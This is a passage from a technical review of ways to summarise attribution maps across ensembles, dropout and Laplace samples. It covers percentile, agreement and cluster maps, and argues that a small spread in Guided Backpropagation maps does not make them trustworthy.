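The attribution for A is similar in all the networks. Three of them rely heavily on B and two do not use it. C counts for the class in some networks and against it in others. The next table gives the summaries defined in this section.

| Summary | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
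| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.08 | 0.82 | 40.5 |
| Stabilised coefficient, constant 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 3.7 |
| 5th percentile | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of networks scoring above 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

### The mean, the spread and their ratio

Write $r_n^{(s)}$ for the score that network $s$ gives feature $n$. The mean map and the spread map contain, for each feature,

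$$\bar r_n = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} r_n^{(s)}, \qquad s_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(r_n^{(s)} - \bar r_n\big)^2}$$

Dividing by $S-1$ instead would make every spread about 12% larger with five draws.

The mean of B is 0.54, a score that none of the five networks gave it. Anyone who saw only the mean map would conclude that B is moderately important, when it is very important to three networks and irrelevant to two. The spread of 0.44 shows that the networks disagree, but not that they split into two groups. Scores scattered evenly between about −0.2 and 1.3 would have the same mean and spread.

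Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro combine the two maps into the coefficient of variation,

$$\mathrm{CV}_n = \frac{s_n}{\bar r_n}$$

In their work on sanity checks, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye use the ratio of the spread to the mean to show both in a single picture. This works well for A and B, since a spread of 0.44 matters more for a score of 0.54 than for a score of 50. It is badly misleading for C, whose positive and negative scores nearly cancel, giving a mean of 0.01 and a ratio of 40.5. On a colour scale, C would be about fifty times as bright as B, although its spread is slightly smaller. The ratio is also unstable. If the fifth network had scored C at −0.05 instead of 0.05, the ratio would be −40.5, and with a score of exactly 0 it would be undefined.

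Chen and colleagues repair the ratio by taking the absolute value of the mean and adding a small constant $\kappa$:

$$\frac{s_n}{|\bar r_n| + \kappa}$$

The repaired ratio can no longer be negative or undefined. But for a feature like C, it depends heavily on the constant, and is 20 with $\kappa = 0.01$ but 3.7 with $\kappa = 0.1$. It also depends on the units of the scores. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 leaves the plain ratio unchanged, but with $\kappa = 0.01$ it lowers the repaired ratio for A from 0.08 to 0.006. So $\kappa$ has to suit the attribution method, and two repaired maps are comparable only if they use the same constant on the same scale.

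Taking absolute values of the individual scores before averaging also keeps the ratio from becoming very large, since the ratio for five non-negative scores can't exceed 2, but it hides the networks' disagreement about direction. The scores for C become 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.37 and a ratio of 0.45, so C looks steadier than B. This is acceptable if the question is whether C affects the output, which the networks broadly agree it does, but not if the direction of the effect matters.

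Figures of these maps need to show the original scale. Chen and colleagues rescale each summary to run from 0 to 1 before drawing it, as is common. A spread map whose largest value is 0.001 then appears to show as much spread as one whose largest value is 0.5.

### When the average map explains the average prediction

People who use several networks usually average their predictions, so they would like the mean map to explain that average. For some methods it does. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov and colleagues write an attribution method as an operator $T_x$ that takes a function and returns a map at the input $x$. If the operator is linear and doesn't depend on the weights, then

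$$T_x\big[\mathbb{E}_W f_W\big](x) = \mathbb{E}_W\big[T_x[f_W](x)\big]$$

For the plain gradient, the map of the average prediction equals the average of the maps, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The same holds for Integrated Gradients if all the networks share a reference input, because the method adds up gradients along a path and multiplies by a distance that is then the same for every network. The mean map then keeps completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the average prediction minus the average prediction at the reference input.

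A ReLU network has no derivative at an input where one of its units is exactly at its switching point. Bykov and colleagues prove that this almost never matters. Each network has such kinks only on a set of inputs with probability zero, so, except on another set of inputs with probability zero, the networks with a kink at the given input contribute nothing to the average. For a continuous distribution of weights, the proof also takes for granted that the average and the derivative can be swapped. This holds whenever the networks' steepest slopes have a finite average. A finite set of sampled networks doesn't need this condition.

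Using the theorem saves memory, because one can load each network in turn, compute its map and add it to a running total. Explaining the average prediction directly means holding every network and its intermediate results in memory at once.

The choice of which output to average can change which feature ranks as most important. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and one network gives class A a lead of $4x_1$ over class B while another gives it a lead of $x_2$. At (1, 1), the mean gradient of the leads is (2, 0.5), so $x_1$ ranks first. The mean gradient of the probability of A is (0.04, 0.10), so $x_2$ ranks first, because the first network is already 98% sure of A and its probability barely changes with $x_1$. The theorem holds in both cases, but each mean gradient explains a different average prediction. Ensembles normally average probabilities, and then only the mean gradient of the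 probability explains what the ensemble does.

To see why linearity is needed, take two networks that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. Their average is 1 for every input, so $x_1$ has no effect on it, and the correct score is 0. At $x_1 = 1$ the methods give:

| Method | First network | Second network | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
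| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Absolute values fail because $|1| + |-1|$ is not $|1 - 1|$. Guided Backpropagation fails because it depends on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. It blocks the negative signal in the second network, so the mean is 0.5. It would also return 0.5 for one large network that contained both networks side by side and averaged their outputs. But it would return 0 for a network that always outputs 1, which computes the same function as the large one. "The map of the average prediction" is therefore not well defined, and the mean map can't be expected to equal it.

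If each network's gradient is computed for its own top class, the mean gradient explains the average of the networks' highest scores, which is not the score of any class. Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging also means that the mean map no longer explains the average score for a class, because each map is multiplied by a different factor.

Chen and colleagues name Grad-CAM and LIME as methods whose mean map generally differs from the map of the mean prediction. Grad-CAM's maps differ because it multiplies gradients by activations and then discards negative values. The version of LIME they use selects features with a penalty that makes the fit nonlinear in the network's outputs. An ordinary least-squares fit is linear, so the two maps would be equal if LIME used that fit and the same perturbations for every network. Occlusion is also linear if the scores keep their signs,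 but they take absolute values, so the mean maps in their tests are not quite occlusion maps of the ensemble.

### Percentile maps and agreement

A percentile map shows a chosen percentile of each feature's scores across the draws. With 100 draws, the 5th percentile map shows each pixel's fifth-lowest score. Chen and colleagues take the score with rank $\lceil \alpha S \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the percentile as a fraction and $S$ is the number of draws. With five draws, this rule makes the 5th percentile the minimum and the 95th the maximum.

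Bykov and colleagues call the 5th percentile the intersection map and the 95th the union map. A pixel with a positive score in the intersection map has a positive score in about 95% of the draws. A pixel can appear in the union map if it has high scores in only a few draws. For a photograph of a cat, the ordinary map highlighted nearly the whole animal except the whiskers. The intersection map highlighted only the eyes and nose, and the union map included the whiskers.

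Bykov and colleagues (2020) found that the median map was hardly distinguishable from the original network's map, but the other percentile maps were noticeably different. For a photograph classified as "castle", the ordinary map gave positive scores to the castle and to a lamppost in front of it. At the 5th percentile the lamppost's score was negative, so in at least some of the dropout draws it counted against "castle". A watermark in a photograph of a horse stayed positive at the 5th percentile. Other researchers had already shown that networks trained on this dataset used the watermark to recognise horses. The percentile map shows that this reliance persists under dropout, which is good evidence that the watermark wasn't highlighted just because one map was noisy. It doesn't show whether a separately trained network would also rely on the watermark, because every draw was a thinned version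 of the same trained network.

They found that 100 draws were enough to estimate percentiles like the 5th, but noted that the 1st percentile and below would need more. With 100 draws, the 1st percentile is the lowest score, so one unusual network can change it.

The names "union" and "intersection" are slightly misleading, because each pixel is summarised on its own. If we add a pixel D to the example, with a score of 0.9 in the two networks that ignore B and 0 in the other three, every network relies on either B or D, but the intersection map gives both pixels 0. The union map gives both 0.9, although no network uses them together. A percentile map also need not resemble any map in the sample. In the original example, the scores of A, B and C add up to between 0.3 and 2.2 in the five networks, but to 0.2 in the 5th percentile map and 2.3 in the 95th. So percentile maps don't inherit completeness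 from Integrated Gradients.

If enough networks disagree, the intersection map can be completely blank. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi found this with voltage waveforms. They rescale every sampled map to run from 0 to 1, so each map has a zero somewhere, and zeros in different places can together cover the whole waveform. With 20 draws from their whole-network Laplace approximation, the 5th-percentile map was blank for 8 of 150 waveforms. With 100 draws it was blank for only one, because the 5th percentile is then the fifth-lowest score instead of the lowest. For a network trained with dropout, 99 of 3,000 maps were blank. The published scores for low percentiles are averages over only the maps that were not blank.

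An agreement set turns the question round. It fixes a threshold $\delta$ for what counts as relevant and keeps the features that exceed it in at least a fraction $\eta$ of the draws:

$$\left\{\, n : \frac{\#\{s : r_n^{(s)} > \delta\}}{S} \ge \eta \,\right\}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the agreement set in the example contains only A when 90% agreement is required, A and B at 60%, and all three pixels at 40%. Agreement sets carry the same information as thresholded percentile maps. With 100 draws, a pixel exceeds $\delta$ in the 5th-percentile map exactly when at least 96 of its scores exceed $\delta$. Chen and colleagues define these sets but leave testing them to later work.

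Bykov and colleagues draw the agreement fraction as a map, which they call UAI+. Their formula gives the probability that a pixel's score lies below the threshold, but this must be a mistake, since their pictures and test results make sense only for the probability that it lies above. To make thresholds comparable between attribution methods, they divide all positive scores by the largest score in any of the sampled maps and set the threshold at 0.05. One extreme draw can therefore make the threshold too high. In the example the largest score is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.045 in the original units. If a sixth network gave some pixel a score of 20, the threshold would rise to 1, and A would disappear from the map even though the other five networks agree on it.

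### Which summary finds the object

To compare summaries, one needs images in which the relevant pixels are known. Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on random photographic backgrounds, so that only the digit could help the network. They drew 100 relevance-propagation maps for each of 10,000 test images and scored every summary in two ways:

- The localisation AUC is the probability that a random pixel on the digit has a higher score than a random pixel of the background. Guessing gives 0.5.
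- Relevance mass is the share of the map's total positive score that lies on the digit. Guessing gives 0.25 here.

The table shows the results from Bykov and colleagues' preprint. The version published in 2025 gives the same numbers rounded to two decimals. The ensemble has no entry for a single network because it has no set of average weights to use as that network.

| Summary | Ensemble: AUC | Ensemble: mass | Laplace: AUC | Laplace: mass | Dropout: AUC | Dropout: mass |
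| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | – | – | 0.535 | 0.846 | 0.535 | 0.918 |
| Mean | 0.497 | 0.936 | 0.503 | 0.851 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Intersection (5th) | 0.156 | 0.9999 | 0.149 | 0.783 | 0.170 | 0.988 |
| Union (95th) | 0.877 | 0.774 | 0.863 | 0.700 | 0.858 | 0.870 |
| UAI+ | 0.786 | 0.898 | 0.783 | 0.794 | 0.714 | 0.937 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map covers the object best, while the few pixels that stay positive in the intersection map almost certainly belong to the object. UAI+ is a compromise between the two.

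The intersection map's AUC of 0.156 is far worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking, so that the most negative pixels come first, would give an AUC of 0.844, almost as good as the union map's 0.877. The reversed map would also come close to the union map for the Laplace approximation (0.851 against 0.863) and for dropout (0.830 against 0.858). Pixels on the digit must often behave like C, with high scores in some networks and strongly negative ones in others, while background pixels stay near zero in all of them. A high percentile then ranks the digit first, a low percentile ranks it last, and the mean doesn't separate it from the background. This suggests that much of the union map's success comes from the width of the distribution. A map of the spread alone might have done about as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

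The relevance mass of 0.9999 also needs care because the measure ignores negative scores and would give a perfect 1 to a map whose only positive pixel was on the digit. The small number of remaining pixels probably explains the Laplace result, an average mass of 0.783 with a standard deviation of 0.407 across images. If every score were either 0 or 1, the standard deviation at that average would be almost the same (0.412). Most likely, the intersection map scored close to 1 for about 78% of the images and had no positive pixels for the rest, which counted as zero.

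Bykov and colleagues also tested the percentiles on microscope images of lung tissue from 200 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A network with 87% accuracy classified small patches of tissue as cancerous or not, and pathologists had marked individual cancer cells with dots. The AUC for finding the marked cells rose steadily with the percentile:

| Summary | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.653 |
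| Mean | 0.664 |
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| Median | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

Here even the lowest percentile beats guessing, so the scores on cancer cells can't be as evenly split between positive and negative as those on the digits. Bykov and colleagues propose giving pathologists low percentiles to show where the evidence is most certain, and high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour is the worst mistake. The table supports the advice on high percentiles better than the advice on low ones. The 95th percentile scores 0.065 higher than the single network, but the standard deviation across images is about 0.17, and Bykov and colleagues report no paired test and no relevance mass for these images. They also haven't tested the maps with pathologists,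 which they list as a limitation.

### A different ranking for voltage faults

Chen and colleagues found a different ranking when they compared summaries of occlusion maps from five networks. They again measured relevance mass, along with intersection over union, which here compares the fault with an equal number of the highest-scoring points. If a fault is 100 points long and 46 of the 100 selected points lie inside it, the intersection over union is 46/154, or 0.30. The table covers the seven kinds of fault that don't fill most of the waveform.

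| Summary | Overlap with the fault | Relevance mass inside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Mean | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| 5th percentile | 0.273 | 0.193 |
| 25th percentile | 0.282 | 0.182 |
| Median | 0.265 | 0.164 |
| 75th percentile | 0.224 | 0.154 |
| 95th percentile | 0.251 | 0.135 |
| Variance | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.142 | 0.163 |

The mean map has the best overlap, and the 5th percentile has the most relevance mass. Chen and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the edges of a fault, where the networks disagree. Taking the minimum over five networks suppresses these edges, which concentrates the remaining relevance in the core and raises the mass. But the overlap measure always selects a fixed number of points, so when edge points drop out, points outside the fault replace them. The 5th percentile still beats the single network on both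 measures, whereas the mean map gains overlap but loses mass.

The high percentiles that did so well on digits do badly here, probably in part because these maps contain only absolute values. With signed scores, a low percentile pushed the relevant points below the background. That can't happen here, so a low score means that the point was unimportant to at least one network. The measures, the attribution method and the number of draws also differ, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

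The averages also hide large differences between faults. For swells, where the voltage rises for a while, the overlap is 0.77 for the mean and 0.45 for the 95th percentile. For spikes, the 95th percentile does better, at 0.21 against 0.12 for the mean. For interruptions, where the voltage drops almost to zero, the mean map reaches an overlap of only 0.11, but the coefficient of variation reaches 0.33. The coefficient measures disagreement between the networks, which was greatest where the interruption begins and ends. Occlusion itself probably contributes to the mean map's low overlap, as Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest, because replacing nearly zero voltage with zeros changes hardly anything.

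Their own experiment, with 100 draws from a whole-network Laplace approximation and 3,000 waveforms of all 15 kinds, confirms only part of this. The 5th percentile again raised the relevance mass, from 0.641 for the original network to 0.656, and lowered the overlap from 0.677 to 0.643. But the mean map was worse than the original on both measures, with a relevance mass of 0.613 and an overlap of 0.664. Averaging an ensemble can cancel the individual errors of separately trained networks. The Laplace draws all come from around one trained network, so averaging them may only blur that network's map.

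The effect of the percentile again depended on the fault. The relevance mass at the 5th percentile rose from 0.437 to 0.627 for swells but fell from 0.125 to 0.078 for interruptions. For impulsive transients, which last only an instant, the overlap fell from 0.235 to 0.013. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi point out that any rule for picking the best percentile for each fault from these results would have to be tested on new data.

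### Clusters of maps

All the summaries so far treat features one at a time, so they can't show which scores occur together. In the five-network example, networks 1, 3 and 5 use B and give C a positive score, while networks 2 and 4 ignore B and give C a negative score. Averaging within each group gives two maps:

| Group | Share of networks | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
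| Networks 1, 3 and 5 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Networks 2 and 4 | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | −0.45 |

These two maps describe the sample far better than the overall mean of (0.80, 0.54, 0.01). They also show that the disagreements about B and C are linked, which no pixel-by-pixel summary could reveal.

For real images, Bykov and colleagues use Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method that other researchers had designed for comparing the maps of many different images. Applied to many maps of one image, it works as follows:

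1. Rescale each map and shrink it by averaging neighbouring pixels, so that tiny shifts don't count as differences.
2. Link each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the maps most similar to it.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the Laplacian matrix of this network of links. Each eigenvalue of exactly zero corresponds to a group with no links to the rest, and values close to zero indicate groups with few links.
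4. Take the number of small eigenvalues before the first large jump as the number of clusters, and sort the maps into that many groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
5. Average the maps in each cluster, and report the share of maps in it.

They tried this on an image of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, using a network with a dropout rate of 0.5. The procedure found seven clusters, whose average maps emphasised different parts of the trousers. The preprint presents such clusters as the network's several prediction strategies. The published version describes the method more cautiously, no longer assuming that a cluster corresponds to a separate peak of the posterior. This caution is justified because dropout at this rate removes half of the units at random, and some of the clusters may reflect which units were missing.

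Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used k-means to sort 500 maps of a waveform into five clusters. The waveform contained an oscillatory transient, a brief high-frequency disturbance, and all the sampled networks classified it correctly. In the tightest cluster, relevance was concentrated on the transient, and across the other clusters it shifted gradually away. One would expect this gradual shift if k-means had divided a continuum of maps into five, since it returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not there are gaps between them.

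Clustering methods that set the number of clusters automatically can also find groups in data that have none. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) clusters the attributions of models with similar accuracy and, as a control, repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, which leave the models nothing real to learn. The 20 control runs still produced two clusters on average, so finding two clusters is not in itself evidence that the models use two strategies. The similarity between attribution maps was more informative, because its distribution for models trained on the real labels barely overlapped with the one for shuffled labels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions was about 0.94, where 1 would mean no overlap.

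The same study clustered the models by their predicted probabilities. This gave a single cluster in 97 of 100 splits of the data, and the groupings from predictions and from attributions agreed no better than chance. Comparing only the models' predictions would therefore not have revealed the groups in their explanations.

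## Whether a small spread means a trustworthy explanation

An attribution map can vary little because it barely depends on the network, so a small spread doesn't show that the explanation is right. In their comparison of explanation methods (a 2024 preprint that appeared at a 2025 workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference), Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro treat a small spread as a sign that an explanation is right and prefer the method that varies least. They conclude that Guided Backpropagation gives the most certain explanations, but there is good evidence that its maps vary little partly because they barely depend on the network.

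### Comparing the methods by eye

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro sampled networks in four ways (ensembles, dropout, DropConnect and Flipout). For images, they explained each sample with Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and frogs, and FER+, which contains photographs of faces with eight expressions. Their small image network had three convolutional blocks and then two fully connected layers. Each block had a convolutional layer, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals) and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window). They also predicted Californian house prices from a table with eight features, using four fully connected layers, and compared Guided Backpropagation with LIME on that task.

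The evidence that Guided Backpropagation is more certain comes mostly from example images. For a photograph of a truck, its mean maps were brighter than those of Integrated Gradients in the relevant regions, and its spread maps were darker. For a surprised face, its mean maps showed the facial features more clearly, while those of Integrated Gradients looked scattered. The spread and coefficient of variation for Guided Backpropagation were low around those features with all four ways of sampling networks. The preprint doesn't give an average spread over either dataset, so readers can't tell from it how typical these two images are.

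The two methods' spread maps are also hard to compare because they have different units. A Guided Backpropagation score is a kind of gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the distance from the reference input. If a pixel is 0.1 brighter than a black reference and the gradient varies by 0.5 between networks, the Integrated Gradients score varies by only about 0.05. The coefficient of variation removes the units, but cancelling signs inflate it more for Integrated Gradients, because Guided Backpropagation blocks most of the negative signals. (Both of the pair's papers also print the formula for the standard deviation without its square root. This is presumably a slip, but if they computed it that way, the ratio would depend on the units as well.)

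Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many steps, so using more steps brings the map closer to a fixed result and doesn't add noise. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's suggestion that the method is noisier than Guided Backpropagation because it accumulates spurious activations over those steps is therefore unlikely to be right. More likely, ordinary gradients are noisy to begin with, and Guided Backpropagation removes much of the noise along with the negative signals.

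On FER+, the networks often predicted an expression that differed from the label, so Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro repeated the face example with maps that explained the true class instead of the predicted one. The Integrated Gradients maps changed only slightly, and the Guided Backpropagation maps even less. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that most of the sampled networks may have predicted the true class anyway, in which case most of the maps would have been the same in both versions. Alternatively, Guided Backpropagation may produce much the same map for any class. The paper doesn't report how many of the sampled networks predicted "surprise", so the example can't show which of these reasons is correct.

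The housing data evidence is a set of bar charts for one entry in the table. LIME's mean scores were generally smaller than those of Guided Backpropagation, which Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro interpret as less agreement among the individual LIME explanations. But if five networks all gave a feature a score of 0.1, the mean would be small even though they agreed perfectly. The coefficient of variation is better evidence, and it was only slightly higher for LIME on several features. LIME's random perturbations also add variation, so even this difference does not necessarily mean that the networks disagreed more.

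Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that Guided Backpropagation, combined with any of the four ways of sampling networks, can give "useful and highly confident explanation distributions". They repeat in the abstract of their workshop version that Guided Backpropagation's explanations have low uncertainty.

### A map that ignores the network has no spread

A method's explanations can have zero spread and still contain no information about the network. An edge detector, a classical program that marks the places in an image where the brightness changes sharply, takes only the image as input, so running it once for each of 100 sampled networks returns 100 identical pictures. The spread is zero at every pixel, and the coefficient of variation is zero wherever there is an edge. In the notation of explanation distributions, $\tau_x(\theta)$ is the same for all weights $\theta$, so $Q_x$ puts all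 its probability on one map, however uncertain the weights are. Coverage bands would not reveal the problem either, because every new map would fall exactly on the band. Ranking methods by how little their explanations vary would therefore put the edge detector first.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compared the maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it.

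A tiny network shows how the method can hide disagreement. Suppose five networks compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with two hidden units and different values of $b$. At $x = 1$ the maps are:

| Value of $b$ | Gradient | Integrated Gradients from 0 | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
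| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The feature raises the score in two networks, lowers it in two others and has no effect in the fifth. The networks differ only at the second hidden unit, and Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative signal to that unit, so it returns 1 for every network. Choosing the method with the smallest spread would therefore mean choosing Guided Backpropagation, the only method that is wrong about all five networks.

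### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

In large image networks there is a more general reason for the small spread. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the method partly reconstructs the input image. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and completely random weights. Nobody could learn anything useful from an explanation of such a network, but Guided Backpropagation still returns a recognisable picture:

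1. The convolutional layer cuts the image into small overlapping patches and multiplies each patch $y$ by many filters $w$. A filter responds only if the product $w \cdot y$ is positive.
2. On the way back, Guided Backpropagation drops all the filters that did not respond to the patch, and all those that count against the chosen class.
3. The signal that reaches the patch is a weighted sum of the remaining filters, with only positive weights.
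4. Random filters point in all directions, but the ones that responded all lie within 90 degrees of the patch. Their sideways parts cancel, so the sum points in the direction of the patch.
5. Put back in their places, the copies of the patches form a picture of the image.

Step 4 rests on a short calculation. If the entries of $w$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, then

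$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

For example, if a patch has two pixels, (1, 1), and the four filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), only the first two filters respond. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), a dimmer copy of the patch. The choice of class affects only which of the random output weights are positive, so with enough filters every class gives the same picture. The plain gradient also keeps the filters that count against the class, so each filter is as likely to be subtracted as added, and the map looks like noise rather than a copy of the patch.

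The number of filters needed is realistic. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 by 3 colour pixels. In their experiments, 256 larger filters gave a recognisable picture of a cat. A fully connected network did not produce one, because each hidden unit covers the whole image and recovering so many pixels at once would take far more units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the picture was worse than with 64 convolutional filters.

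Training changes the picture but doesn't make it specific to a class. Early filters in a trained network respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the recovery is only partial. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a standard image network, in three ways:

- For 10,000 photographs, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. It was much larger for plain gradients than for Guided Backpropagation.
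- They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as "busby" (a fur hat). The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.
- They kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights. The Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. Randomising only the first convolutional layer, by contrast, made it blurry.

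This matters for ensembles because image networks usually learn edge filters in their first layer. If every member of an ensemble learns them, the Guided Backpropagation maps will be similar even if the later layers combine the edges differently to produce the prediction.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem in many other methods that change the rules of backpropagation. On 200 photographs, most of these methods produced almost identical maps for the true class and a random class (structural similarity close to 1). For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. They also replaced the signal at the output with random vectors and sent these back through the network. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction by the time they reached the input.

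For some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, they prove why this happens. These versions pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose every layer uses

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

After three layers, the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) become nearly identical, at (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the last layer, which decides between the classes, has almost no influence on the map. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. The result also matters to anyone who samples relevance-propagation maps, since the spread may depend heavily on which rule they chose.

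### How far the objection goes

The objection means that low variation in Guided Backpropagation's maps is no reason to trust them more, but it doesn't show that the maps are wrong. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tested whether several methods find the parts of an image that matter to the network. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the network's output fell. On 1,000 photographs and three networks, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

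This is compatible with the theory of image recovery. The trained filters let through the parts of the image that strongly activate the network, and in a photograph of a single object, those parts are probably on the object. Sixt and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images each contain only one class of object, so it is easy to overlook that a map is the same for every class. A map can therefore correctly highlight a truck without showing why the network chose "truck" over "automobile".

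The theory also doesn't cover the housing experiment, which used fully connected layers and no images. Guided Backpropagation's maps do reflect some differences between networks. For the toy networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which fully capture how the networks differ. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's image network is much smaller than VGG-16, so its maps may depend more on the later layers. They could check this by computing maps for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and measuring how much the maps differ.

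The larger spread of Integrated Gradients may reflect real differences between networks. If separately trained networks rely on different pixels, an accurate method has to return different maps. But part of the spread could come from erratic gradients that have little to do with the decision. Measuring the size of the spread isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

### Randomisation tests for single maps

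*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones in stages, from the output to the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The label test trains a second network on shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95%, which it can achieve only by memorising them. The test then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps stay the same, the method can't help find faults in a network or explain what it learned from the labels.

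The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps reportedly stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Their corrected results still show that the maps don't depend on the later layers, but no longer show that they are independent of all the weights. This agrees with the findings of Nie and colleagues.

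The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the maps were also similar by measures that ignored the signs of the scores. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values. If an image shows a digit on a black background and the reference input is also black, the method gives the background a score of zero for any network.

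### Randomisation tests for the spread

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye presented versions of these tests for explanation distributions at a 2024 workshop of the computer vision conference ECCV. Beyond a change in the map, these versions require the spread to grow as more layers become random, and to be larger for a model trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on the real labels. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye reason that uncertainty should indicate how correct an explanation is, so destroying what the network has learned should increase it.

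An edge detector would fail these tests because its spread is zero before and after randomisation, so the tests are useful for ruling out methods that ignore the network. But a good explanation distribution may not have to pass them, because the spread measures disagreement between sampled networks, and random networks don't always disagree more than trained ones.

A linear version of the earlier toy unit, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, shows how the outcome can depend on the sampling method. If an ensemble's starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, training reduces it to 0.35 because it fixes the sum of the two weights. Randomising the networks restores the standard deviation to 0.5, so the ensemble passes the test.

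Dropout at a rate of 0.5 uses one trained network with both weights at 0.33, and the spread of each feature equals the size of its weight. Randomisation replaces each weight with a random number. If that number has a standard deviation of 0.5, it is smaller in size than 0.33 about half the time, so a given feature's spread grows or shrinks by chance. The two methods started with nearly the same spread, about equally far from the exact posterior's 0.71, so accuracy does not explain the difference in their test results.

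### Results on the housing data

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye reported the following results for the two tests. A dash means that they did not test the combination.

| Data | Sampling method | Guided Backpropagation: weights | Guided Backpropagation: labels | Integrated Gradients: weights | Integrated Gradients: labels | LIME: weights | LIME: labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
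| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | pass | pass | pass | pass | – | – |
| Housing | Dropout | pass | fail | – | – | fail | pass |
| Housing | DropConnect | fail | fail | – | – | fail | fail |
| Housing | Flipout | fail | fail | – | – | fail | pass |
| Housing | Ensemble | pass | pass | – | – | pass | pass |

Ensembles passed all four of their tests, which all used the housing data. According to the abstract, they also pass with Integrated Gradients, but the table has no result for this combination. The paper's conclusion that dropout always passes contradicts the table, where dropout failed two of its four tests on the housing data. Guided Backpropagation failed five of its eight tests on the same data. At least by the pair's own standard, this counts against their earlier claim that Guided Backpropagation works well with any way of sampling networks.

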